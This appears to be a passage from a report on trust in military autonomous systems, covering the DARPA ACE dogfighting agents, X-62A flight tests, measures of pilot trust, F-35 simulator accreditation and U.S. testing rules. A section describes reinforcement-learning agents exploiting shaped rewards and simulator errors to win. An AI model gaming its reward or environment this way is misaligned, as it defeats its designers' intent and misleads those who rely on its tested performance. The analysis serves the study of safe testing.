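which is true when *L* is below about 33. In a simulator, a crash might cost her 10 points of embarrassment, so she lets the vehicle drive. In combat it might cost 1,000, so she takes the wheel, although her opinion of the vehicle has not changed at all.

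Now suppose that someone is shooting at her and she would fail at 8 crossings in 100 because she can't concentrate on driving. She should then leave the driving to the vehicle, however large the loss is. Whether danger is a reason to rely on the machine more or less therefore depends on how it affects the person's own abilities. The staged fire suggests that frightened or hurried people will accept guidance when they have little other information. But those people had met the robot minutes earlier and had no training with it, whereas a soldier may know well how her machine behaves. She also works in a team. In Nayyar and Wagner's virtual building, many people followed a crowd running the other way instead of the robot, and a new squad member who trusts a machine might similarly follow a squad that ignores it.

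The civilian results give some support for using a well-matched simulator to predict how people will rate a working machine in a safe live exercise. They give much weaker support for using one to predict what a crew will do after the machine fails. If crews abandon a faulty machine in a desktop simulator, their commander shouldn't assume they would also abandon it in a real, smoke-filled corridor.

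None of these experiments included an enemy. No one used the other cars on the campus to deceive the Wildcat, and the rescue robots failed when the researchers told them to. An enemy tries to cause failures and chooses when to do it. Suppose that a machine fails on 5 tasks in 100 without interference, and that jamming or decoys make it fail on 20 of those 100. It would also fail on 4 of the 80 undisturbed tasks, for a total of 24. A crew that trained without interference, and whose trust carried over perfectly from the simulator, would still expect 5. The enemy also has a reason to concentrate on tasks that the crew has stopped checking, so their trust can do more harm if he understands what the simulator taught them.

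## Dogfighting software: from a simulated contest to the X-62A aircraft

In 2019 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, began a programme called Air Combat Evolution (ACE). It aimed to have software fly a fighter in a dogfight, a close-range fight between aircraft, while the pilot on board managed the wider battle. In its programme announcement, DARPA promised methods to "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict human trust" in the software, Defense One (2019) reported. The aims of calibrating and increasing trust can conflict, because calibrating a pilot's trust sometimes means lowering it.

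Engineers trained ACE's software in a simulator and then flew it in a real jet, and researchers studied pilots in simulators and in the air. The programme therefore had a chance to measure how well the software's performance and the pilots' trust carried over from simulation to flight.

### The contest of August 2020

DARPA first held a contest, the AlphaDogfight Trials, to find out whether software could learn to dogfight. The Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) at Johns Hopkins University built the simulator and ran the event, which DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe in *AlphaDogfight Trials*. Eight teams entered programs, known as agents, that flew simulated F-16 fighters one-on-one. In the final round, on 20 August 2020, an agent from Heron Systems beat Lockheed Martin's by 16 kills to 4 and then fought a human.

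The human pilot, call sign Banger, flew F-16s and had graduated from the Air Force's Weapons Instructor Course. He wore a virtual-reality headset that displayed his opponent's distance, relative height and closing speed, so that he had roughly the same information as the agent. They fought five times from neutral positions, and the agent won every fight, usually shooting him down almost as soon as the two aircraft met. He survived the early passes only in the fifth fight, by manoeuvring aggressively.

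Five wins in five fights give a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 100% for the agent's chance of winning, if the fights were independent. They probably weren't, because Banger could learn from one fight to the next, and he might have found a counter with more practice. But luck is an unlikely explanation. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) reports that Lockheed's runner-up agent also beat a graduate of the same course 5-0.

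### How an agent learns whatever the simulator allows

Lockheed's agent learned to fight through reinforcement learning, trial and error with a numerical score. Fifty times per simulated second, the agent receives the state of the fight, including both aircraft's positions and speeds, and sets the flight controls and throttle. The simulator calculates what happens next and returns a score, called a reward. Over many thousands of fights, the training program adjusts the agent to choose actions that have led to high total rewards. The result is a policy, a rule that links each situation to an action.

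An untrained agent almost never gets its gun on target, so a reward for hits alone comes too rarely to teach it much. Lockheed's engineers added smaller rewards for intermediate steps, such as getting behind the opponent. DeMay and colleagues warn that extra rewards like these often encourage unintended behaviour.

Pope and colleagues show how closely an agent's tactics follow its rewards. Their agent switched between three policies. One earned rewards for getting behind an opponent, the position fighter pilots traditionally seek. The other two earned rewards for pointing the aircraft's nose at the opponent from any direction, and they learned to attack from all sides, including head-on.

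An agent exploits a simulator's mistakes in the same way, because it can't tell a mistake from a real advantage. Suppose a simulator correctly lets an aircraft turn at 12 degrees a second, except in one narrow band of speeds, where it wrongly allows 14. A half-turn takes 12.9 seconds inside the band and 15 outside it. An agent that stays in the band will win more often, so training will push it to spend much of each fight in the one condition where the simulator is wrong. An engineer who checked the simulator at randomly chosen speeds might call the error negligible.

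Aerospace Testing International's *AI-fighter pilot to be tested this year after successful simulations* quotes Colonel Dan Javorsek, then ACE's programme manager, as saying that earlier agents had been "brittle" when they moved to the real world. He said this was because some had relied too much on features that existed only in the simulation.

Lockheed's agent was sensitive to much smaller differences. Pope and colleagues ran identical networks on two types of graphics processor and found that their outputs differed by about one part in a million, probably because the processors rounded numbers differently. Those differences built up over a fight and sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team fixed this by cutting off the extra decimal places. Real sensors and air introduce far larger disturbances, though a disturbance can change who wins one fight without lowering an agent's win rate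 over many.

### What the contest left out

Neither side fired simulated shells. An aircraft damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and within a narrow cone in front of its nose, 2 degrees wide. At a distance of *d* feet, the damage per second was

(3,000 − *d*) ÷ 2,500.

The formula did not include ammunition, the time shells take to reach the target, or the chance that a well-aimed burst would miss. An aircraft also lost the fight if it flew below 1,000 feet.

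| Left out or simplified | In the contest | Probable effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor error | Agents received exact data on both aircraft. | Helped the agent, which could use exact figures 50 times a second. Banger had to read them from a display. |
| Weapons | There was only a gun, and aiming it was enough to cause damage. | Helped whichever side could aim better for a fraction of a second, which was the agent. |
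| Safety rules | There was a minimum height, but the published scoring rules include no penalty for a near-collision. | Helped the agent, whose best attack was head-on. |
| Risk and physical strain | Banger was in a studio, with no danger and no acceleration. | Unclear. He was spared the strain of a real fight, but he lost physical cues and was using unfamiliar equipment. |

DeMay and colleagues acknowledge that perfect information was unrealistic. They don't report a rerun with any of these features restored, so the last column is a judgement, but simple calculations suggest the effects could have been large.

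At 1,500 feet, the edge of the cone is 26 feet from its centre. If a sensor misplaced the opponent by 30 feet to one side, an agent that aimed perfectly at the reported position would do no damage.

A safety rule could matter just as much. If two aircraft fly straight at each other at a constant closing speed of *v* feet per second, and one keeps its aim from 3,000 feet until it breaks off at *d* feet, the damage it does is

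(3,000 − *d*)² ÷ (5,000 × *v*).

*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that in the real dogfights that followed in 2023, the aircraft came as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was the closing speed (1,760 feet per second), a pass that continued to 500 feet would do 0.71 units of damage, while one that ended at 2,000 feet would do 0.11. Breaking off at 2,000 feet would therefore reduce the damage by 84%, but it would also remove most of the danger, since at 500 feet the aircraft are less than a third of a second from a collision.

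Fighter pilots rarely take head-on gun shots, which are difficult and dangerous. Banger used tactics close to those taught for the F-16, against an agent that could not be killed. Ignoring the danger might also be an advantage in a real war, but not in an aircraft with a pilot on board, which is what ACE planned to use.

Javorsek (2022), in *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith*, a briefing he gave after leaving the programme, attributes the win to both better aim and better decisions, while DeMay and colleagues emphasise aim. The difference matters because precise aim depends on precise data, whereas the agent might still make good decisions with worse data. The fifth fight is some evidence that it also made good decisions, since it won even after its quick shots had failed.

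### Into a real cockpit

DARPA had planned to fly the agents on small uncrewed aircraft before putting them in a full-sized jet, but it skipped that step when the X-62A became available. The X-62A, also known as VISTA, is a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School uses for experiments. Engineers can program it to handle like other aircraft. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) estimates that going straight to the X-62A saved at least a year.

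In early December 2022, AI agents from three companies (EpiSci, PhysicsAI and Shield AI) and from APL flew the X-62A over several days at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Their opponents and weapons were simulated. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, by then the programme manager, reported no major problems but "some differences" from the simulated results, which he called normal for a first move from simulation to flight. DARPA's announcement doesn't describe the differences or their size.

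In September 2023, in trials lasting a couple of weeks, the agents flew the X-62A against a real F-16 with a human at the controls. They began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks. According to Kohler, the team made 21 test flights in total and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Safety pilots in the X-62A could switch the agent off at any time, but never had to during the dogfights. DARPA's programme summary, *ACE*, reports that the combat tests continued in 2024.

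Officials told reporters that the agents "performed well in general", but withheld the win-loss record on national security grounds, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. Hefron argued that asking who won misses much of the tests' purpose. That's fair if the tests mainly aimed to show that learned software could fly safely near another aircraft. But without the record, outsiders can't tell how much of the advantage from the 2020 simulated contest carried over to real flight.

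Even the full record might not show whether an agent's win rate differs between simulated and real fights. If an agent won 80% of its simulated fights and 12 of 20 real ones, the 95% confidence interval for its real win rate would run from about 36% to 81%, so the data would still be consistent with no gap between the two rates.

The real dogfights still lacked some of what the contest had left out. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), written by an Air Force test pilot, notes that the X-62A did not integrate real-world sensors or face uncooperative opponents. The agent must therefore have received the other aircraft's position in some other way, presumably by radio from that aircraft, which an enemy wouldn't provide.

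Flight hours are also scarce. Javorsek compares ACE with self-driving cars, which companies have tested for two decades on thousands of vehicles. Testers of combat aircraft had one jet and "very few" hours. He cites an estimate that it would take 275 million miles of driving to show that a self-driving car is as trustworthy as a human driver. If crewed fighters crashed once in 50,000 hours, an agent would have to fly about 150,000 hours without a crash before testers could be 95% confident that it was no worse. Javorsek proposes converting full squadrons into test aircraft, which he thinks could provide thousands of hours.

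### Narrowing the gap between simulator and aircraft

One remedy is to vary the simulator's physics during training, a technique called domain randomisation. In each practice fight, the aircraft might be a little heavier, respond a little later or receive slightly wrong data about its opponent. If the band of speeds with the false turning advantage moved from fight to fight, an agent would gain little by learning to stay in it. However, a policy that works acceptably in every version of the aircraft may not be the best in any of them. The technique also protects only against errors in the properties that engineers thought to vary. Pope and colleagues listed it as future work, along with imperfect information, so the Lockheed agent that won 5-0 had trained without it.

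Engineers can correct the simulator more directly with flight data. They compare the path the aircraft flew with the path the simulator predicted, adjust the simulator, and train or test the agent again. Frank Kendall, the Air Force secretary under President Biden, saw this process when he flew in the X-62A on 2 May 2024. He later recalled that testers collected data in flight, ran a million simulations overnight to adjust the software, and flew again the next day, according to Military Times.

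If each of those simulations had been a full five-minute fight, they would have added up to more than nine years of flying. Only computers that run many fights at once, faster than real time, could finish them in a night. But a million runs can't correct an error that the day's flight didn't expose. If the aircraft had flown only at medium altitude, the simulator might still be wrong near the ground, and a million runs there would then give a precise but incorrect answer.

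A separate layer of software can also limit what an agent is allowed to do. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes one for the X-62A that uses control barrier functions. These are mathematical rules that restrict an aircraft more tightly as it gets closer to a limit. A simple version for height would be

descent rate ≤ *k* × (height − minimum height).

If *k* is 0.1 per second, an aircraft 2,000 feet above its minimum altitude may descend at up to 200 feet per second. At 500 feet above the minimum, the limit is 50 feet per second, and at the minimum the aircraft must stop descending. If the pilot or agent commands a faster descent, the software changes the command just enough to obey the rule. A real system needs more complicated rules because an aircraft can't change its descent rate instantly.

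The Guardrails software passed all 14 of its test points in flights between 9 and 20 September 2024, including some in which a pilot deliberately tried to break its limits. A human was flying, so the tests don't show whether the limits would work equally well with a learned agent. An agent trained without the limits would also encounter a new difference between simulator and aircraft, because the aircraft would sometimes not carry out its commands. Engineers can avoid this by including the limits in training.

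The team could also revise the flight software quickly, sometimes within a day according to Breaking Defense, which is useful when flights keep exposing problems. But the team changed 100,000 lines over 21 flights, an average of nearly 5,000 per flight, so the flights did not all test the same software. A pilot who flew with the agent on Monday might have an outdated idea of it by Friday, even if every change was an improvement. Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the Test Pilot School, said there was not yet a way to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning.

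### What the pilots' trust looked like

ACE started measuring pilots' trust before its agents could fly a full-sized jet. For this work, researchers at the University of Iowa used L-29 jets, two-seat trainers with sensors in the cockpit. According to Aerospace Testing International, an agent generated the control inputs and a safety pilot in the front seat carried them out. It seemed to the evaluation pilot in the back seat that the agent was flying. The arrangement resembled the hidden-operator experiments with drone crews and Marines, except that software, rather than a person, made the decisions.

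The evaluation pilot had a battle-management task to do while the aircraft fought. Sensors recorded where his head and eyes pointed, so researchers could compare the time he spent looking outside to check on the agent with the time he spent on his task. The researchers also recorded the time per disengagement, which is the flying time divided by the number of times the pilot switched the agent off. Javorsek called this a major metric for the programme. He took the idea from self-driving cars, whose makers report miles per disengagement.

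Like a simple trust rate, this metric doesn't show whether a pilot stepped in at the right moment. Suppose two pilots each fly for ten hours with an agent that makes four serious mistakes. The first takes over at each mistake. The second takes over four times when the agent is flying well, and doesn't step in for any of the mistakes. Both score 2.5 hours per disengagement, even though only the first pilot relied on the agent appropriately.

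Zero disengagements are just as hard to interpret. The safety pilots never used their switch in the X-62A dogfights, which could mean that the agents flew well or that the pilots were too tolerant. The total time also matters, because if the dogfights had added up to ten hours, a record of no disengagements would still be consistent with a true rate of about one every three hours.

*Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) reports the main published experiment. Across nine live-flight scenarios, nine pilots managed a mission while monitoring an agent in a dogfight. The researchers identified three possible signs of trust: how often pilots disengaged the agent, how much they checked on it, and how hard they were working. They used conventional trust questionnaires to validate them, but left for future work the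 question of whether the measured trust was appropriate, too high or too low.

Workload complicates the other two measures. In a master's thesis at Iowa, *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, Thompson (2022) investigated how workload varies with factors such as the distance between the aircraft and their relative positions. Researchers need that information before they can treat extra glances as a sign of distrust.

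In a later study that ACE partly funded, *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell (2026) tried to change where pilots looked. Pilots worked on combat tasks during live manoeuvres while an agent was "simulated to be in control". They performed the tasks better, trusted the agent more and had a lower mental workload when a system helped them divide their attention.

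ACE's goal for the arrangement was better task performance, but the increase in pilots' trust improved its calibration only if they had previously trusted the agent too little.

### Deciding when trust is too high

SoarTech, a company that also entered an agent in the 2020 contest, led a team that worked on the missing comparison between trust and performance. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, sets out its approach, which borrows a definition from the researchers Okamura and Yamada. It uses three probabilities of success at a task: the pilot's own, the agent's, and the pilot's estimate of the agent's. The pilot overtrusts the agent when

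estimate of agent > pilot's own > agent's actual,

and undertrusts it when all the signs point the other way.

This definition counts an error only if it leads to the wrong choice about who should fly. Suppose a pilot would win 50% of fights from a given position and the agent would win 60%, but the pilot thinks the agent would win 95%. She overestimates the agent by 35 points, which is overtrust by Lee and See's definition but not by SoarTech's, because she should let the agent fly anyway. If jamming then cuts the agent's chance to 40%, she overtrusts it by SoarTech's definition too, even though her estimate hasn't changed. A system that corrected her only then would have to detect the jamming immediately.

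SoarTech planned to estimate pilots' trust from their behaviour and physiological signals such as heart rate. Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human – AI Trust* (2021) reports that the team measured and modelled trust during ACE's first phase, and that the next step was to compare that trust with the agent's capabilities.

The company also designed cockpit displays to correct miscalibrated trust and tested them with pilots in virtual reality. One showed whether the agent classified its position as offensive, neutral or defensive. Another showed the estimated chance of winning in the next 30 seconds, and a third warned of sharp manoeuvres a few seconds in advance. Pilots found the first useful, though some wanted to see it only when the aircraft was on the defensive. The manoeuvre warning wasn't fully working, and the team expected it to be more useful in a real aircraft, where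 pilots feel the acceleration.

The estimated chance of winning proved difficult to calculate, and Taylor says it must be reliable to be useful. He proposes basing it partly on how the agent has performed in similar situations. For an agent with few flight hours, most of those situations would come from simulation. If the agent won 75% of simulated fights from a certain position but would win only 50% of real ones, the display would show 75%, and a pilot who believed it would overestimate the agent's chance of winning by 25 percentage points. The gap between simulation and reality would then lead even a pilot who had never used the simulator to trust the agent too much, leaving that pilot worse off than one who had learned to ignore the display.

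Javorsek favours building trust more gradually, as carmakers did by adding one driver-assistance feature at a time. His example is Death Claw, a system that took over the final part of aiming a gun. Pilots tested it in 2017 on the aircraft that later became the X-62A. It substantially improved their performance, and they all commented favourably. A pilot can see within seconds whether such a system has aimed well, but needs longer to judge an agent that flies an entire fight, because a bad early turn may not cause trouble until much later.

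### The simulator event and the planned trust flights

In late January 2023, the Test Pilot School hosted what DARPA called a Trust Capstone, which used simulators to gauge how well pilots and agents were aligned. DARPA planned to follow it with trust-calibration flights in the X-62A later that year. DARPA's announcement included no simulator results. Its later summary of ACE covers the dogfights but not the trust flights, so it is unclear from these accounts whether the trust flights took place.

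When the 2020 contest ended, a DARPA official said that ACE would move to "measuring pilot trust on actual aircraft" (DARPA, 2020). The Iowa flights did that, but their published findings concern trust in the air, not whether trust gained in a simulator carries over to the aircraft. The flights could have supplied the comparison that the Marine and Army experiments lacked if some pilots had started in the simulator and others had gone straight to the aircraft.

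### What a safety pilot does to the measurements

In Corridor Business Journal's *UI flight expert briefs DARPA on AI in aerial combat*, Highland said that a pilot in an ACE dogfight puts "his or her life in the hands of an AI algorithm". In the L-29, the pilot's life also depended on the safety pilot in the front seat. Suppose an agent would cause a fatal crash in one fight out of 1,000, and a safety pilot would prevent 99 out of 100 such crashes. The risk would fall to one fatal crash in 100,000 fights. A passenger who doesn't intervene under those conditions may be trusting the safety pilot, as the volunteers in the automated Wildcat on the Bristol campus may have trusted its safety driver.

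A safety pilot can also affect the results by refusing or softening a dangerous command before the evaluation pilot reacts. Researchers then don't learn whether the evaluation pilot would have taken over. The evaluation pilot may also trust the agent more because its mistakes were hidden. Researchers could reduce this problem by logging every command the safety pilot refused or softened, and by asking evaluation pilots separately how much they trusted the agent and the safety pilot.

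Kendall's flight has the same limitation. It was a public show of confidence, but the X-62A flew with safety pilots, and the team had been testing since April to prepare for the flight, according to Johns Hopkins APL. His decision to fly was evidence that he trusted that whole arrangement. A pilot alone in a fighter, or one directing an uncrewed wingman from another aircraft, would not have the same protection.

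Removing the safety pilot to measure trust without his influence would be reckless with software that changes daily. The measurements can still be useful for comparisons. If pilots check an agent half as often with a new display, and the safety pilot is present both times, his presence doesn't explain the difference. But his presence makes the absolute level of trust a poor guide to what a pilot would do without him.

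### Fights with more aircraft and less information

DARPA's follow-on programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), covers some conditions that the 2020 contest left out. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* describes its plans to study fights between several aircraft, where agents see only part of the situation and conditions may differ from those they trained on. This work was still planned in 2025. A related Air Force project, VENOM, would let agents use sensor data from ordinary F-16s. Both are more demanding tests of trust than a dogfight in which the aircraft's positions are shared, because an agent can fly perfectly and still fail if its information about the enemy is wrong. The pilot might be relying on the same information and have no independent way to check it.

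European companies have also moved learned agents into fighters. In 2025 the German defence company Helsing flew its agent in a Gripen E, made by Sweden's Saab, with a pilot on board. The flights were practice for combat beyond visual range, where aircraft fight with radar and missiles. At that distance a pilot can't judge the agent by looking out of the window, so ACE's gaze measures would need to track which displays the pilot checks.

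## The F-35 simulator and the rules for letting simulation stand in for live tests

The X-62A team could run a million simulations overnight but had only one aircraft to check them with. Other programmes face a similar imbalance, so somebody has to decide when a simulated result counts as evidence about the real machine. The Pentagon decided this for the F-35 fighter in 2023, when it let pilots finish the operational tests in a simulator. The public record of that case shows what the simulator's builders had to do before anyone would accept its results. The case offers no direct evidence about trust in an AI partner, because the F-35 has a pilot on board and isn't one.

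The F-35 simulator is called the Joint Simulation Environment. Pilots sit in linked cockpits at Naval Air Station Patuxent River, Maryland, and fly against simulated aircraft and air defences, so it counts as a virtual simulation in the Pentagon's scheme. Each cockpit runs "F-35 In-A-Box", Lockheed Martin's digital model of the aircraft. The main public source on the simulator is the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office oversees weapons testing for the Pentagon and reports to Congress.

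### Why the ranges were not enough

In an operational test, military crews use a weapon in realistic missions to find out whether it works. The F-35's tests included 89 missions over open-air ranges, 75 live weapon events and 64 missions in the simulator, according to congressional testimony by Schmidt (2024), who headed DOT&E at the time. The simulator therefore accounted for 42% of the missions.

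DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, the office's report for fiscal 2021, describes those 64. Eleven were defences against enemy aircraft, 22 were against cruise missiles, and 31 combined attacks on aircraft, ground targets and air defences. They required dense, layered enemy defences with the latest equipment. On the ranges, emulators transmitted radar signals in place of surface-to-air missile batteries, but the newest threats weren't available there.

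Schmidt also said that test facilities for electronic warfare were too limited to fully assess a new self-protection system on the F-15, and that his office was still helping to develop an aerial target to represent the most advanced fighters.

The F-35 simulator covered missions that testers had no way to fly live, which is one of the best reasons to use simulation. The Air Force's operational test agency, AFOTEC, still describes it as a supplement to open-air testing.

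### Why it was late

Lockheed Martin was originally developing the simulator. In 2015 the F-35 programme office moved the work to a government team, which expected to finish in 2017. The date then slipped by nearly a year every year. DOT&E said in 2021 that this was because the team had underestimated how hard it would be to connect so many complicated models and get the result accredited. Three outside research institutions reviewed the project that May and concluded that it needed more money and people.

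Once the simulator was ready, pilots flew all 64 test missions in one month, September 2023, whereas the open-air missions had taken more than two years. This speed is an advantage of simulation, but it came after eight years of preparation, so a programme that budgets only for the month of testing will badly underestimate the work involved.

### How engineers checked the models

In official usage, verification establishes whether the software does what its designers specified. Validation establishes how closely the simulation matches the real world for a particular purpose. Accreditation is the official approval to use the simulation for that purpose.

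Suppose a designer specifies that a simulated wingman's radio link never drops. The simulator passes verification if the link never drops. The same software might also pass validation for teaching pilots which commands the wingman accepts, but it would fail validation for teaching them what the wingman does under jamming.

Engineers compared the F-35 simulator with flight-test data at two levels. They first examined individual components. In October 2022, the accrediting official considered 74% of the component packages likely to pass, according to DOT&E's fiscal 2022 report. Engineers also had to check that the models worked correctly together, because models of a radar and a missile can each match their own test data and still produce a false result if one passes information to the other too late.

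The simulator then needed approval from several bodies. The operational test agencies recommended accreditation, and the programme's executive committee accredited it "with limitations" on 1 September 2023. The programme office certified it as ready, with 65 known deficiencies in the models of the aircraft, its surroundings and other forces. DOT&E said in its fiscal 2023 report that it had examined how the testers would work around those deficiencies and judged that the tests would be adequate. Schmidt told Congress in 2024 that the tests had been adequate. The full assessment is classified, so outsiders can't see how large the remaining errors were or how much they affected the results.

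Checking a simulator also takes a lot of live flying. On the ranges, a system called Open-Air Battle Shaping works out in real time whether a simulated shot would have hit, removes participants judged to have been hit, and records what happened. Schmidt called its data essential to validating the simulator. In fiscal 2022, however, poor preparation and problems with the system invalidated some trials.

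An invented example shows why the amount of flight data matters. Suppose a simulator predicts that a radar will detect an aircraft at an average of 45 miles. In real flights, the average is 42 miles, and individual results typically differ from that average by 4 miles (one standard deviation).

| Live flights | Standard error of the average | Gap of 3 miles, in standard errors | Significant at the 5% level? |
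|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 miles | 2.4 | Yes |
| 4 | 2.0 miles | 1.5 | No |

The simulator is equally wrong in both rows, but a team with only four flights would find no significant difference and might call it validated. A better rule is to decide in advance how large an error is tolerable, say 2 miles, and accept the simulator only if the data rule out a larger one. With four flights, the 95% confidence interval for the error runs from about −3 to 9 miles, so the simulator would fail this rule for lack of evidence.

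Flight data also can't check every part of the simulation. Engineers can compare the simulated F-35 with a real one, but they can't fly against an opponent's newest missile system if no test range has one. The models of such systems presumably rest on intelligence reports and engineering judgement. The models that mattered most to the 64 missions were therefore probably the hardest to check with live flights. Leaving them out would have meant no test against those threats at all, but any errors in the intelligence would carry over into the results.

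Records of the aircraft's own faults can be incomplete too. According to DOT&E's fiscal 2025 report, *F-35 Lightning II*, pilots sometimes have to reset the aircraft's mission systems in flight. The maintenance software doesn't log these resets automatically, and pilots have tended to under-report them. A simulator that took its failure rates from those records would simulate an aircraft more reliable than the real one. Builders of a simulated AI partner could easily make the same mistake if operators restart the real one without reporting it.

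### Why approval for one use doesn't cover another

The F-35's model has to be updated as the aircraft changes. Engineers began installing a model of newer aircraft software at Patuxent River in August 2024. In its fiscal 2024 report, DOT&E expected a version usable for training about a year later, with accreditation for testing to follow. By the next report, the plan was to deliver an initial version in late 2025 after limited checks and finish accreditation in early fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. Accreditation at both Patuxent River and a second site in Nevada was due in the last quarter of that fiscal year.

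Pilots may therefore train for a year or more in a version of the simulator that testers can't yet use for scored trials. This is sensible for practising procedures, but riskier if pilots are also learning what the aircraft can survive, because no one has finished checking that part of the simulator.

DOT&E had raised a related worry some years earlier, when the programme office put its training branch in charge of the simulator, which still needed enough fidelity for scored tests. A training branch can reasonably accept approximations that would ruin a test. The reverse can also happen, because different uses depend on different features of the simulator.

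| Use of the simulator | What it mainly has to get right |
|---|---|
| Judging whether an aircraft survives modern air defences | The aircraft's radar signature, and the enemy's sensors, missiles and tactics |
| Teaching a cockpit procedure | Controls, displays and the order of events |
| Teaching pilots how far to trust a software partner | How often the partner fails, under which conditions, and what the pilot can see when it does |

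The 2023 accreditation covered the first row and a piloted F-35. Pilots have since also used the simulator with uncrewed wingmen. For that use, someone must also check that the simulated wingmen make the same mistakes real ones would, which an accurate F-35 model does not establish.

Keeping models current also costs money that programmes don't always set aside. In its initial contract for the current upgrades, the F-35 programme planned to fund only two releases of the aircraft model after the version now in preparation. It had only one delivery under contract beyond the release due the following year, which DOT&E called unacceptable.

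### What the rules require

The central American rule is section 4171 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which Congress first enacted in 1989 under a different section number. A major weapons programme may not go beyond low-rate initial production until it has completed initial operational testing. Under the rule, operational testing does not include an assessment "based exclusively on" computer modelling, simulation, or an analysis of documents such as design specifications.

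The F-35's tests clearly met the rule against relying "exclusively" on simulation, since most of the missions were live. But the section sets no minimum share of live trials, so the managers of a programme with one live flight and 1,000 simulated ones could argue that they had met it too. The safeguard against this is the judgement of the director of DOT&E, who must approve the plan as adequate in writing before testing starts, and afterwards report whether the tests were adequate and whether they confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat.

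The law also restricts production more than use. If the department decides to put a weapon into operational use before the final production decision, the director must report as soon as practicable, but the department need not wait to use the weapon. Companies had built 628 F-35s for the US services by the end of September 2023, the month the simulator tests finished. The department did not approve full-rate production until the following March. Many crews could similarly receive an autonomous system and form their views of it well before its operational tests were complete.

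*Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998), a report by a National Academies panel, takes a firmer position than the statute. It holds that simulation is no substitute for operational testing, but that it can help design live tests and evaluate their results.

The Defense Department's Instruction 5000.61 requires organisations to verify and validate the models and simulations that support the department's decisions, and requires an official to accredit each one for its intended use. Congressional negotiators on the defence act for fiscal 2019 were concerned that programmes were using models "in lieu of real world testing" without having verified, validated or accredited them. According to the negotiators' statement, reproduced on the contracting website Wifcon, the act would give test organisations access to all the validation data.

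The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomy in weapons, requires rigorous verification and validation and realistic operational testing to show that a weapon will function as expected against an adaptive enemy. It also requires training that teaches operators and commanders what the system's autonomy can and can't do in realistic conditions, which comes close to requiring calibrated trust. Like the statute, it doesn't set a number of live trials. A developer can use simulation as part of the evidence, and the reviewing officials have to decide whether the evidence as a whole is realistic enough.

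### A smaller test office

Rules that leave so much to judgement need experienced people to apply them. On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel and to end its contractor support within a week. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), says an internal review found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require and that slowed weapons delivery. It puts the savings at more than $300 million a year. The office could ask for contractors again after 60 days.

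Critics attacked the decision at once. In a letter that June, Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that the cuts would lead to service members' deaths and waste money (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). That October, she and Representative Donald Norcross warned that the cuts put oversight of about $74.5 billion at risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025). The watchdog group POGO asked in *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* how the office could still do what the law requires.

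The best evidence on the effects comes from *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). It gives Hegseth's side some support, since the reorganisation streamlined some processes. But the remaining staff had taken on more work than they could handle, sometimes in fields they didn't know. Work on one support contract stopped, which disrupted access to test data for about two months. Staff told the auditors that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls.

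The number of programmes the office oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after years of little change, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The cuts don't account for the whole drop. Some programmes had finished testing, others had merged or been cancelled, and the office decided it no longer needed to oversee some others.

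These findings rest heavily on what DOT&E's own staff told GAO, who have an interest in the size of their office. GAO's summary has no example of a weapon that reached troops with a fault the old office would have caught, though it may be too early for one to appear. Still, one reported gap in expertise is electronic warfare, and a reviewer without that background will struggle to tell whether a simulated enemy jams as a real one would.

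Staff also worried that the armed services could avoid some test requirements by choosing the "middle tier" route, a faster way to buy weapons. GAO asked Congress to consider whether to explicitly require oversight of such programmes. This matters for AI partners if the services acquire them through fast routes or as software updates, outside the large programmes that section 4171 was written for.

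### Simulation in the 2026 AI strategy

In January 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, issued an AI strategy with seven leading projects (Department of War, 2026). One of them, Ender's Foundry, is meant to accelerate "AI-enabled simulation capabilities" and the feedback between simulation, development and operations. It is named after the novel *Ender's Game*, in which children win a real war that they believe is a simulation.

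The same memo lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to fast fielding. It creates a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute, and it tells the department to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". The board can't waive section 4171, which is a statute. On a plain reading, it could waive parts of Instruction 5000.61 and Directive 3000.09 because they are department policy, although the memo mentions neither.

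Hegseth argues that delay has victims too. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he says the department now treats barriers to AI development as operational risks. If an opponent adopts a useful system two years earlier, soldiers may die for lack of it, and those deaths won't appear in any test report. The strategy also calls for continuous experiments in the field, with feedback from operators within days. These could expose faults sooner than a formal test years later, and would let users work with the real machines. The memo does not say that simulation should replace live tests.

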